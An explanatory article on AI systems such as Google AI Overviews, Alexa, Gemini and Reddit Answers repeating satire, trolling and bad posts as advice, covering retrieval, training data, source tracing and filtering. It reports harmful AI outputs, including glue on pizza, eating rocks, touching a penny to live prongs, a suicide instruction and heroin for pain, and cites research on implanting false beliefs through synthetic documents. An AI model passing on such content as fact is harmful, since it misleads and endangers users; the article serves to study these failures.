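# Jokes, satire and trolling repeated by AI systems as serious advice

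## How a joke turns into advice

AI systems that answer questions sometimes repeat a joke as fact or advice. The best-known cases date from May 2024, when Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are AI search summaries, answers that a language model writes and Google shows with or above the ordinary search results. Within two weeks, users had found Overviews that recommended eating a small rock a day and, based on an old Reddit comment, adding glue to pizza to keep the cheese on. Both recommendations came from jokes that people had written years earlier, expecting readers to recognize them as jokes.

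Non-literal text is text whose author does not mean what the words say. Satire, the most important kind here, is invented or exaggerated content written to mock, often in the form of a news report, as in the American satirical newspaper The Onion. Sarcasm is saying the opposite of what one means, usually to mock or criticise. Parodies, hoaxes and April Fools' stories are also non-literal. Trolling is posting false or provocative text to amuse oneself or to mislead others, including AI systems. It overlaps with all of these, but a satirist normally wants the reader to get the joke and leaves cues that the text should not be taken literally, whereas a troll may prefer to leave none.

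People also miss the cues that something is a joke. In August 2005, during an argument about creationism on a Christian web forum, a user named Nathan Poe wrote that someone will always mistake a parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it includes a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. His remark became known as Poe's law, which now covers parodies of any extreme view. If the law is right, the words alone will sometimes not be enough for any reader, human or machine, to tell whether a text is sincere.

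### Two routes into an answer

A joke can reach an answer through a model's training, or through a search that the system runs when someone asks a question.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it web pages, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) to make the correct next word a little more probable. A joke in the collection shifts the weights just as an encyclopedia entry does. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed the effect of learning from sincere mistakes. It used 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Models of the time, including GPT-3, often gave the popular wrong answer, which they had learned by imitating human text.

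A single joke in the training data probably has little effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on machine-written articles and textbook pages that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model usually began treating the claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). These figures do not carry over directly to pretraining, because the researchers gave an already trained model many documents about the same claim, whereas in pretraining any one joke appears among a vast amount of other text. Still, they suggest that the most concerning jokes are those repeated on thousands of pages, especially pages that present them as serious.

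Taking down the original page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to change the data before the next training run or train the existing model further. Editing a single fact directly in the model's weights is unreliable. When Slocum and colleagues tried to insert claims with one such method, AlphaEdit, it often changed one aspect of a fact but left related answers unchanged.

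In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches passages from the web or a database when a user asks a question, and a model then writes an answer from them. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* describes this as very probably the design behind AI Overviews, and Google describes a customised model tied into its web ranking systems. With retrieval, a single page is enough to turn a joke into advice, even if the page is only a day old, as long as it matches the question better than anything else the search finds.

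The repair can be correspondingly quick. The operator can drop the page, exclude the site, pass the publisher's name to the model or show no answer, and the change takes effect with the next question. *Google's AI search setback*, a Platformer newsletter issue from the same month, reported that the rock advice was already gone. But later searches can still find copies of the joke elsewhere on the web.

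Retrieval and training also leave different traces, though some jokes will have reached a model through both. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model accepted a statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Versions trained on thousands of documents asserting the same falsehood stated it as their own knowledge. So a link or an "according to" in an answer suggests retrieval, while an error that persists with search switched off suggests training.

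### Where the cues go

Someone who reads a satirical article on its own site can recognise the joke from the publisher's name, the page design, the other absurd headlines and the tone. There may also be a label such as "humour", or replies from people laughing. Common knowledge helps too, and in the case of the rocks it is enough by itself. Some of these cues are more easily lost than others when the text is copied or processed.

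| Cue | After copying to another site | After cutting into passages | After paraphrase in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | The new host's name takes its place | Gone unless the system attaches it | Gone unless the answer names it |
| Page design | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Tone | Intact | Depends on the passage | Mostly gone |
| Replies | Usually gone | Gone if they fall in another passage | Gone |
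| Labels | Often gone | Gone if they stand in a heading | Gone unless the answer repeats them |
| Clash with common knowledge | Intact | Intact if the passage holds the claim | Intact |

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a retrieval pipeline to resemble those in real use. Their program extracted the raw text of each web page, leaving out everything visual as well as the web address, publication date and page headings. It then kept only the 512-token window of text that best matched the question. The study covered contested questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and not satire, but a joke put through the same steps would lose its publisher, its design and most of its labels before it reached the model.

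Language models can pick up on tone, but those tested in one study made little use of it. The study gave 2023 models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, two passages with opposite answers and told them to use only the text provided. The models largely ignored whether a passage cited scientific references or kept a neutral tone. Relevance influenced them much more, and they favored a passage noticeably more often after the researchers added an opening line saying it was about the question. By that standard, a satirical headline that answers an odd question almost word for word is highly relevant.

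A publisher's name can still influence which claims a model accepts if the system passes the name on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory records about fictional people, buildings and events, and attributed each record to an invented source. The models tended to favour government bodies, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last, although repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Because the newspapers were invented, the study didn't test whether models recognise The Onion by name. A preference for respectable sources also makes a model more likely to accept a joke once a respectable site has copied it.

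An AI system can repeat a joke as fact even when the page explains the joke. Proof News described an AI Overview about which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It drew on an alumni association article whose subheading explained that the graduates only shared presidents' names, and that their parents liked the presidents or "had a sense of humor". The article credits Andrew Johnson, who died in 1875, with 14 degrees from classes including 1947 and 1965. Labels may also have little effect in training, even when they stay attached to the text. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document declaring its contents false. The notices weakened the model's learning of the claims only for egregious falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, although the model easily identified the documents as false when asked.

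Paraphrase removes even more context, because the reader no longer sees the source. In *Information is Relational*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues that a satirical site works only because its audience knows it is satirical, and that a summary placed between reader and publisher breaks that understanding. One of her examples is an Overview about Mount Rainier, the volcano near Seattle. Citing a study by state geologists, it gave the mountain little chance of erupting in most people's lifetimes, "with the possible exception of the very end". The line came from The Needling, a local satirical paper. An alert reader can still notice the joke but doesn't see the paper's name, which would have confirmed it.

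### The question "How many rocks should I eat?"

The Onion published "Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day" in 2021. It reads like a wire story, with a Berkeley dateline and an expert, Dr Joseph Granger, who praises the vitamins and minerals in rocks and suggests hiding them in peanut butter or ice cream. In the last sentence, geologists issue a warning after several overzealous Americans went to hospital for trying to eat boulders.

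That same year ResFrac, a geological software company, put the text on its website. The Onion had happened to illustrate the piece with a photograph of a geophysicist who advises the company, as ResFrac explained in a note it later added to its page, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). The copy kept the words and a link marked "Read the full article", but it left out The Onion's masthead and neighbouring headlines, so the joke now appeared without them on the site of a company that works in geology.

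For three years almost nobody asked how many rocks to eat. Then Ben Collins, one of The Onion's new owners, drew attention to Google's response to "how many rocks should I eat each day", according to The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion*. The Overview recommended "at least one small rock a day" and cited "UC Berkeley geologists", as the journalist Parker Molloy (2024) noted in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion*. Readers were thus given the joke's invented authority instead of its real author. One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) pointed out that the ordinary Google results apparently turned up the same joke, though the source was easier to see there. The Overview also repeated a 2005 Onion joke when asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, answering black.

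Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied in a company blog post that "practically no one" had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that there was little serious content about it on the web. The Overview had "faithfully linked" to satire, a copy of which was on a geological software provider's site. Google called this lack of serious content a "data void" or "information gap".

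A data void is a question on which little reliable text exists, so a joke may be the only page that matches it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) is mainly about people who exploit such gaps for ideological, economic or political ends, which nobody had done with the rocks. According to its summary, most voids do no harm until an event leads many people to search for the same term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd recalled that search engines of the time never indicated that they had too little information, because their designers had built them to return "something, anything". Readers given a list of links could at least see what had been returned. The rock void has since closed. The blogger Nathaniel Tower, for example, has published a guide that recommends eating no rocks.

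Critics thought the explanation excused too much. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* calls the reasoning almost circular, since Google promotes AI answers for precisely the questions that few people ask. In one demonstration, Google requested a seven-day, microwave-friendly meal plan for a student in a dorm, and even a shortened version of that query is too rare to appear in Google's search statistics. The post also quotes Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who blamed the assumption that top-ranking pages are accurate.

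A plainer objection is that the claim was absurd, and a sound system would have recognised this even from a single source. Poe's law does not excuse the failure, since there is no sincere rock-eating movement to confuse with the parody. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs", but test results are less absolute. *ClashEval* (2024) gave six leading models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, along with retrieved passages that were sometimes wrong. The models abandoned correct knowledge for a wrong passage over 60% of the time, but did so less often the further the passage strayed from the truth. The test used altered facts rather than jokes, and did not cover Google's system. Still, models of that generation had some resistance to preposterous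 claims. Google's design probably gave its model little chance to use that resistance, because the company had built Overviews to show only what top web results backed up.

The objection seems right about the rocks. A data void explains why the joke came to the top of the results, but not why the system answered at all. Google more or less conceded this when it added detection for nonsensical queries that should get no Overview. But rejecting the absurd would work less well as a general rule. Retrieval is there partly to correct what a model has wrong or out of date, and a model that discards whatever looks unlikely will also discard surprising news that is true. Satire can also be plausible, so a deadpan story about a minister's travel expenses is harder to recognise as a joke than advice to eat rocks.

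### Repetition and invention

Commentators often described the bad Overviews as hallucinations, the usual word for false statements by a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation by Evidence Retroactivity in LLMs* (2025) defines the word to cover both content that does not match real-world facts and content that departs from its source material. The rock answer is a hallucination in the first sense but not the second, since "at least one small rock" is The Onion's own headline. Google was using the second sense when it maintained that Overviews generally do not "hallucinate". AOL's *How Google's malfunctioning AI risks ruining the internet* made the same distinction more critically, saying that the system had relied on "sources that no human would endorse".

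A repeated joke can be told from an invented claim by looking for a page that contains the claim. If there is none, the model invented it. If there is one and its author was joking, the model repeated a joke. Some answers fall in between. When Platformer checked the rock advice, the dose was one to three rocks a day. That range does not appear in the text on ResFrac's site, though the mention there of "breakfast, lunch, or dinner" may have suggested it. According to AOL, the Overview that called Barack Obama a Muslim came from a misreading of an academic book about religion in America, so the source was serious but did not contain the claim.

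The safeguards that can help depend on the kind of error. Developers commonly address invented claims by retrieving real pages for the model to write from and by checking each sentence of an answer against the page it cites. The rock answer came from a retrieved page and would have passed that check.

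## Check a reported case and trace its source

Most reports of an AI system repeating a joke begin with a screenshot on social media, and a screenshot is easy to fake. To decide whether a case is real and whether it matters, a reader can ask, in order, whether the answer really appeared, where its text came from, whether that text was written as a joke, whether following the answer would hurt anyone, and whether anyone did follow it. This order saves work because a fabricated screenshot has no source to find. It also keeps the reader from assuming that every absurd answer came from a joke.

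### Did the answer appear?

In a May 2024 post about the odd AI Overviews, Google said there were "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some were silly, and others seemed to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. Google said those Overviews "never appeared".

The depression screenshot seemed to show an Overview that cited a Reddit user and suggested suicide as a remedy. An early version of The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) reported it as a real result. The newspaper published a correction on 24 May, after a Google spokeswoman said the screenshot was fake.

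Google's denial is open to question because the company has an obvious interest in disowning the worst examples. But the same post admits to the rocks and the glue, which were embarrassing, and a false denial about three named topics would have been risky if any user had kept good evidence. The spokeswoman's earlier statement to The New York Times is weaker because it grouped examples "that were doctored" with examples "that we couldn't reproduce", and an answer that Google couldn't reproduce may still have been real.

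Failing to reproduce an answer proves little, because the answers change. Google advised people who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves, but that works only until the operator fixes the problem or the system responds differently. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) describes a false answer that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had corrected before the reporter finished the article. On 9 June 2025, a comedian posted a false answer from Google about Canadian time zones, and two days later it was gone. If a second person, unconnected with the first, runs the query and gets the same answer, or if the operator admits the error, the case is almost certainly real. An operator investigating its own system should begin with its logs.

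Having the whole answer also helps. The New York Times described an Overview that told people, in bold type, to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which can produce harmful chlorine gas when combined. The smaller type below explained that they should use first one and then the other. The bold line was still bad, but a screenshot cropped to show only that line would have made the advice look worse than it was. A useful record therefore includes the exact question, the date, the full text and the links.

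### Where did the text come from, and was it a joke?

The links in an answer are the natural place to start, but they can be wrong. In a 2025 case discussed below, Google's Gemini credited a French radio programme and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the material. Odd details are often a better guide. Jokes tend to include invented figures and strange phrases, and in several of these cases the AI's paraphrase kept them unchanged, including an eighth of a cup of glue and a time zone 12 minutes ahead of its neighbour. Searching for such a detail in pages older than the answer will often find the original. If the page has changed since, as a Wikipedia article may have, its revision history can show what it used to contain.

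The search should continue past the first match, because the page the system retrieved may be a copy without the satire label, as with the rocks, or a serious article that quotes the joke to warn people about it.

The best evidence that a text was a joke is its author's word, and several of the authors below have said they were joking. The next best evidence is where it was published, since a newspaper that prints only satire leaves little doubt. Absurdity is the weakest evidence, because people sincerely recommend strange and dangerous things online.

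Judging harm takes two steps that press coverage often treats as one. One is to imagine someone who believes the answer and acts on it. The other is to look for someone who actually did, and to find out whether they were deceived or did it as a stunt.

### Glue on pizza

The glue answer passes the first check because Google cited it in its May post as an example of bad advice from forums. It appeared in response to "cheese not sticking to pizza", which a home cook might type in earnest. A company spokesperson told reporters that the bad examples were "generally very uncommon queries", but that description fits the query about rocks better than the one about pizza.

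The Overview recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce to make it tackier. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the idea to a comment that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. Google was by then paying Reddit $60 million a year under a data-sharing agreement. Press reports of the answer agree on the quantity, but one has "mix" where another has "add". The New York Times was slightly more cautious than 404 Media, writing only that the recipe "seemed" to come from the Reddit post.

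The username and the recipe make it safe to infer that the comment was a joke. Google classed it as "sarcastic or troll-y content". If it was trolling, it was aimed at other Reddit users, since it was posted about a decade before AI Overviews existed.

A cook who followed the advice to put non-toxic glue on pizza would probably have come to little harm, but one who missed the word "non-toxic" might have come to more. The Verge's first report on the answer, which the AI Incident Database has archived, predicted that someone would soon put glue on a pizza "because that's the nature of the internet", and someone did within about two days.

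Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, described the experiment in Business Insider's *Google AI said to put glue in pizza* (2024). She first asked Google whether non-toxic glue was safe to eat and got an AI answer that small quantities might upset the stomach. She then stirred two tablespoons of white school glue into about half a cup of jarred sauce and baked the pizza at 450 degrees for 12 minutes. Steam and fumes came out when she opened the oven, and she briefly worried that she had made a toxic gas. The cheese stayed on, but she ate only a few bites for fear of poisoning herself. The article reports no illness.

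Notopoulos followed the answer but was not deceived by it, since she knew that the advice came from a joke and told readers several times not to copy her. The Search Engine podcast's *How much glue should you put in your pizza?* introduced her as "the one person" who had made and eaten a glue pizza. She was still writing about it at the end of 2025, in Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025), and by then she used AI Overviews "all the time".

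### When the source only quotes the joke

Google stopped showing Overviews on the searches that had produced the glue advice, but the advice reappeared in June 2024. According to 9to5Google, a developer named Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an Overview that again recommended glue, this time citing news articles about the original mistake. The Verge ran the search and got the same result. It also found the information in a featured snippet, an older Google feature that shows an extract from a web page above the ordinary links. Roytburg (2024) reported in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that one of the cited articles was from Business Insider.

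When 9to5Google and Fortune, Roytburg's magazine, later tried similar searches, no Overview appeared. The Verge had already confirmed the result, so the missing Overview suggests that Google had fixed the problem, not that the original report was a hoax.

The checks give a different result here than for the original answer, because the journalists who wrote those articles were serious. A filter that removed satire and old Reddit comments would have let their work through. The question made things worse, because it assumes that glue belongs on pizza and asks only how much to use. An article that mentions an eighth of a cup supplies that amount. Roytburg compared the episode to Google bombing, a prank of the 2000s in which people linked a chosen phrase to a page until that page topped the results for it. Here the press had a similar effect without meaning to. In fairness to Google, hardly anyone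 would ask how much glue to add unless they had already heard the story.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has made the same error with fact-checks. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* collected examples. In one, Alexa stated that the former Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos owned some of 400,000 gold bars at the Bank of England. It attributed this to VERA Files, a fact-checking site that had published the claim to debunk it. Amazon said the responses "were pulled out of context from their sources".

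The "penny challenge" of December 2021 looks like a third instance, and it was more dangerous. When a ten-year-old girl in the United States asked Alexa for a challenge, it told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause an electric shock or a fire. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted about the incident, and Amazon confirmed the error and said it had fixed it, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021).

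The source is also known, because Alexa gave it with the answer. The text that Livdahl posted, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Alexa Recommended Dangerous TikTok Challenge to Ten-Year-Old Girl*, begins with "something I found on the web" and credits the site ourcommunitynow.com. The page was a 2020 article about a TikTok craze. The dare was real and some teenagers took it up, so this case fits the description "a joke repeated as advice" only loosely. As with the second glue answer, software took an instruction from an article about how people had come to be doing something foolish. Livdahl was in the room and shouted "No, Alexa, no!" She added that her daughter was too smart to try it.

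### Other jokes that systems repeated by accident

The texts in this table were not written to influence an AI system, unlike hoaxes that people plant as a test or a protest.

| False or harmful statement | System and date of answer | Original text | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had shut down its chatbot Bard | Bard, then Bing, 2023 | Joke comment on the forum Hacker News | Confusion about a product |
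| Mount Rainier will almost certainly not erupt in a reader's lifetime | AI Overviews, May 2024 | Satirical article in The Needling, 2022 | False reassurance about a volcano |
| Cwmbran, in Wales, has the world's densest roundabouts | AI Overviews, April 2025 | April Fools' story in Cwmbran Life, 2020 | Very little |
| Cape Breton, in Canada, has its own time zone | Google and Meta AI, June 2025 | Satirical article in The Beaverton, 2024 | Missed appointments, wrong clocks |
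| A lewd line about Elon Musk, given as news | Gemini, June 2025 | Comedy item on Radio France | Damage to reputations |
| A heartbeat is bad for the planet, so the listener should end it | Alexa, 2019 | Vandalised Wikipedia article | Suicide |

The Bard case had the longest chain. The Verge noted that it started with a single joke comment, posted on Hacker News, that Google had closed Bard. Someone also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure. When a user asked, Bard cited the comment and said it had already shut down. The user tweeted the reply, a news site wrote about the tweet, and Bing then cited that article as proof. Anyone who checked only Bing's link would have found a real news article about a chatbot's mistake.

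Alexa Vaughn, the founder of The Needling, told GeekWire that its volcano story appeared in Google's Overviews for a few days before Google fixed it. The story jokes that an active volcano is safe except at the very end of a reader's life, so someone who skims the answer and misses the exception sees only the claim that the volcano is safe. Vaughn had a similar complaint about Meta, whose software summarised the comments under a Needling post on Facebook. The summary treated the satire as a real report and described some readers as "skeptical about the report's claims".

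In 2020, Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, published a story crediting the town with a Guinness World Record for roundabouts per square kilometre. He had made up the number and quoted an invented resident. He marked the story as an April Fools' prank that same afternoon, but by the next day a larger national news site had copied it without permission, and he could not get the copy taken down. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* (2025) reports that he discovered the Overview on 1 April 2025 while looking up his old pranks. A screenshot shows the claim, softened by "reportedly", above a page from a driving-lesson website that had also taken the record seriously. Labelling the original as a prank could not correct those copies. Black called it "not a dangerous story", but the experience put him off writing another April Fools' story.

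The Cape Breton answer came from a satirical article by Janel Comeau, a Halifax comedian. Google's version put the island 12 minutes ahead of mainland Nova Scotia and 18 minutes behind Newfoundland. Meta AI explained that the residents felt ignored, paraphrasing a quotation Comeau had invented for a local mayor. Two days after Comeau posted the screenshots, the AI answer no longer appeared on Google, but the article was still the second ordinary search result, according to Daily Hive's *Google and Meta AI cite satirical article about Canadian time zones* (2025).

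One group of specialists took the matter semi-seriously. In *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, Olson (2025) warned the mailing list of the time-zone database, which many computers use for local time, to watch out for Cape Breton on the following April Fools' Day. A false entry in the database could have set real clocks wrong, but the database has human maintainers, and the warning reached them within a day or so of Comeau's post.

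Press accounts made the Gemini case sound slightly worse than it was. An AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, said that when Radio France asked about Musk's alleged Nazi salute, Gemini "responded that the billionaire had 'an erection in his right arm'". The full answer, dated 4 June 2025, is in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and its members studied AI answers to news questions. Gemini attributed the line to a segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". A French listener might have recognised the title, but the answer did not identify the segment as comedy. The prompt had also asked for Radio France sources where possible, so a user who asked only about Musk might not have seen the joke.

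The main complaint is still valid. Gemini used Radio France's name to pass on false information "without mentioning that this information comes from a humorous source", as the broadcaster's evaluator observed. It also changed a past tense to the present in a direct quotation from the comedian.

The oldest and most disturbing case in the table dates from December 2019, when Danni Morritt, a 29-year-old student paramedic from Doncaster in England, was revising with an Amazon Echo speaker. According to GearBrain, Alexa gave the resting heart rate of a healthy adult and then told her to kill herself. Morritt was shocked but unhurt. The story reached the public through a news agency and The Sun, a tabloid, which is a reason for caution. But The Washington Times (2019) reported that Wikipedia's article on the cardiac cycle had briefly contained such wording, and Alexa reads answers from Wikipedia.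 Nobody knows what the vandal intended, but presenting a call for suicide as physiology fits the definition of trolling. Someone reading the article on a screen would have been more likely to recognise the vandalism than someone hearing it in a calm voice.

### Reddit Answers and heroin

In October 2025, Reddit's own AI tool, Reddit Answers, seemed to provide the most dangerous example. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that the tool had suggested heroin and kratom, a plant-based drug, to people interested in pain management. The kratom advice appeared under a thread in a family medicine forum, in an answer titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". The US Food and Drug Administration warns against using kratom because of the risk of liver damage, seizures and addiction.

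Reddit Answers seems to have repeated bad advice rather than a joke. Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the healthcare worker who found the answers described the posts behind them. The kratom post urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. In the heroin post, someone claimed that the drug had saved their life and controlled their chronic pain, and encouraged others to switch to it. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* leaned towards the joke explanation, remarking that the tool seemed badly equipped to handle "snark, sarcasm or potential bad advice".

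Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* quotes a post that says "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life". "Ironically" here seems to mean only that the writer found it strange to owe their life to heroin, not that they were being sarcastic. The AI's answer also mentioned the person's addiction, a detail that a joke about pain relief would have little reason to include. The post reads as an earnest testimonial, so this case should not be grouped with the glue case as a joke taken seriously.

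The headlines also left out the healthcare worker's question, which was about the medical indications for heroin. One of the answers warned about addiction and linked to recovery services, though that doesn't excuse the other answer. Reddit responded by no longer showing related answers on sensitive topics beneath posts, but moderators still couldn't switch the tool off in their own forums. Even a perfect sarcasm detector would have passed both posts as sincere, so a safeguard would have needed a rule about medical advice, or about who may give it, to stop them.

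### TIME quotes The Beaverton

Publications with human editors also make this mistake. A TIME magazine article published on 1 October 2025 mentioned a speech in Halifax by Pete Hoekstra, the US ambassador to Canada. It quoted him musing that Canada would be an easy target for enormous steel tariffs, or for "one patriot missile aimed at Parliament Hill". The line came from The Beaverton, the satirical site that supplied the Cape Breton time zone four months earlier. Hoekstra's team confirmed to the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the quotation was not real, according to Crooks and Liars (2025), and TIME issued a correction.

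Ian MacIntyre, who wrote the line, told CBC that he had considered it "the silliest joke I can write", according to an interview quoted in a Straight Dope forum thread, *TIME magazine doesn’t understand Canadian satire*. Your Kenora's *Canadian satire writer fools Time Magazine with made up quote* reports that he found it "a little scary" that a magazine with TIME's resources had believed it. Hoekstra really had spoken in Halifax and complained about Canadian attitudes, so the invented sentence was only a little worse than his real ones.

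If a person and not an AI tool picked out the quotation, the case shows that humans are an imperfect standard for judging machines. Showing that the two are equally bad would require counting the errors each makes on the same texts. TIME also had only one published article to correct publicly, whereas the AI answers about Cape Breton disappeared from Google within days, and a person who had read one would have had no way of learning that it was wrong.

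### Has anyone been hurt?

The entries on these cases in the two main public collections of AI incidents contain no record of anyone being injured after following a joke that an AI system repeated as advice. The collections can easily give the impression that someone was.

The AI Incident Database collects press reports about harm from AI systems. Its entry on the glue answer and other early Overviews, *Google AI Reportedly Delivering Confidently Incorrect and Harmful Information*, lists seven reports and states that Google's system allegedly "harmed Google users and General public", but names no injured person. The entry on the penny challenge lists Livdahl's daughter as harmed, although she never touched the plug. In both entries, "harmed" seems to cover anyone exposed to the answer.

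The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news stories and classifies them automatically. Its entry on the glue and the rocks, *Generative AI systems deliver misleading answers, risking trust and safety* (2024), lists "Physical (injury)" among the types of harm, though again there is no victim. The machine-written reasons describe advice that could cause harm "if followed", and some then count publishing that advice as harm that has already occurred. The entry also merges the Overviews with an unrelated study of ChatGPT's programming answers. Several of its 15 articles are copies of one another, and one is about the answers on dogs in hot cars and smoking in pregnancy, which Google says never existed. A count of incidents from this source would include at least some fakes.

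Errors in AI Overviews have harmed people, but AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews* does not trace any of the following cases to a joke. Authorities reportedly cited a hunter in Idaho for hunting a day early after an AI search result took its dates from a failed proposal. A man incurred $768 in fraudulent charges after calling a false customer-service number for a cruise line. A Canadian musician lost a concert after a summary wrongly linked him to sexual offences. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026) does not trace its case to a joke either. It covers bad advice for patients with cancer and liver disease, which experts warned could lead to worse outcomes and even deaths.

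In May 2024, Google reported finding content policy violations, meaning harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That figure is relevant to dangerous advice but is a poor measure of how often Overviews repeat jokes in general, because a false record for roundabouts doesn't violate that policy.

The absence of documented injuries is decent evidence that jokes repeated by AI systems have not caused serious harm on a large scale, because a poisoning from glue pizza in 2024 would have been widely reported. It is much weaker evidence against small harms, since both collections depend on the press, and newspapers rarely report an upset stomach or a missed appointment.

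The press also hears mainly about funny answers, which readers are least likely to act on. The less obvious errors came to light largely by luck. Black found the roundabouts because he was searching for his own old pranks, and Comeau, who wrote the time-zone story, spotted it in the AI answers. A plausible joke that its author has forgotten could stay in an AI answer for a long time before anyone noticed.

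## Decide what to do with jokes in training data

A developer collecting text for pretraining can drop the jokes, keep them, or keep them with a note of where they came from. A model trained without any articles from The Onion may fail to recognise one when a search returns it, but a model trained on thousands of copies of the same joke may repeat it as fact. On present evidence, the most sensible policy is to keep satire, label it with the publisher's name, and focus cleaning on false claims that recur on many pages. Most of the relevant experiments used toxic posts, invented biographies or planted falsehoods instead of jokes, so the case for this policy rests partly on analogy.

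### How jokes get in

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The program saves satirical newspapers in the same way as real ones, along with sites that have copied an article without the newspaper's name. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training treats all these pages alike. It gives the example of Tim Cook of Apple, who appears on the web both in biographies that describe his job and in memes with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore". A model receives both as plain text.

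Some developers have used popularity to pick out the better pages, which can favour jokes. The best-known case is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40GB of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Common Crawl, a huge open archive of web pages, was of unreliable quality, and paying people to sort it would have been expensive. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* explains that OpenAI instead relied on Reddit users, collecting pages linked from submissions up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3 (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Removing duplicates and Wikipedia left about eight million documents.

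In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues took a link's Reddit score as a sign that users had found it "interesting, educational, or just funny". Including funny links is a problem because people who upvote an Onion article are usually praising the joke. The filter would therefore have let popular satire through and kept out sincere pages that nobody shared. But it selected linked pages, not comments, so the glue recipe could not have entered GPT-2's data directly as a Reddit comment.

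Comments can enter training data through a licence, such as Google's $60-million-a-year agreement with Reddit. The glue answer could have appeared without any licence, because it came through search and the comment was on a public page. It is also little evidence of what Google's models learned in training. 404 Media nevertheless presented it as the fulfilment of a joke people made when the agreement was announced, that Reddit's silliest posts would poison Google's AI. A licence may even help if the data include the forum's name, the votes and the replies, which can help identify jokes and which a crawler often loses.

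### Dropping sites and filtering pages

The simplest way to remove satire is to exclude a list of satirical sites. This can catch the large ones because a small share of domains supplies most web text. Gao and colleagues found that the 2% of domains with the most documents supplied 65% of the text in DCLM, a large open collection. Each of those domains had more than about 100 documents, and a developer could check the biggest by hand.

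The other 35% came from the remaining 98% of domains, which nobody could check by hand. A copy of the rock article on a software company's site, or of the roundabout record on a driving-lesson site, would probably fall in this group. A list of satirical sites therefore removes the original joke, which carries its publisher's name, and leaves copies that don't, even though the original is more useful for teaching a model which texts are jokes.

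Forums are even harder to handle. Excluding Reddit would remove the glue joke and a lot of sincere cooking advice. Excluding only the subreddits (Reddit's topical forums) that exist for jokes would remove less sincere advice, but it would miss the sarcasm in forums about food, medicine and home repair.

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could label each page separately. But because satire is rare, even a small error rate on sincere pages can remove more of them than satirical ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, lists a pool of 965 million web pages chosen for quality. Suppose one page in a thousand in such a pool were satirical, and a classifier caught 90% of the satire while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It would remove about 870,000 satirical pages and 9.6 million sincere ones. These rates are made up, but any filter for a rare kind of text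 has the same problem. Strange but true news would probably be wrongly removed most often.

Developers of open models already run classifiers over their data, usually to find high-quality text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model in the same series, describes a classifier trained on more than 400,000 web pages labelled by Llama 3 70B. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 5 for academic subject matter and polish. A one-line forum joke would probably score low on both, but a deadpan article in which named geologists discuss minerals might score quite high, because professional satirists write polished prose and imitate serious reporting.

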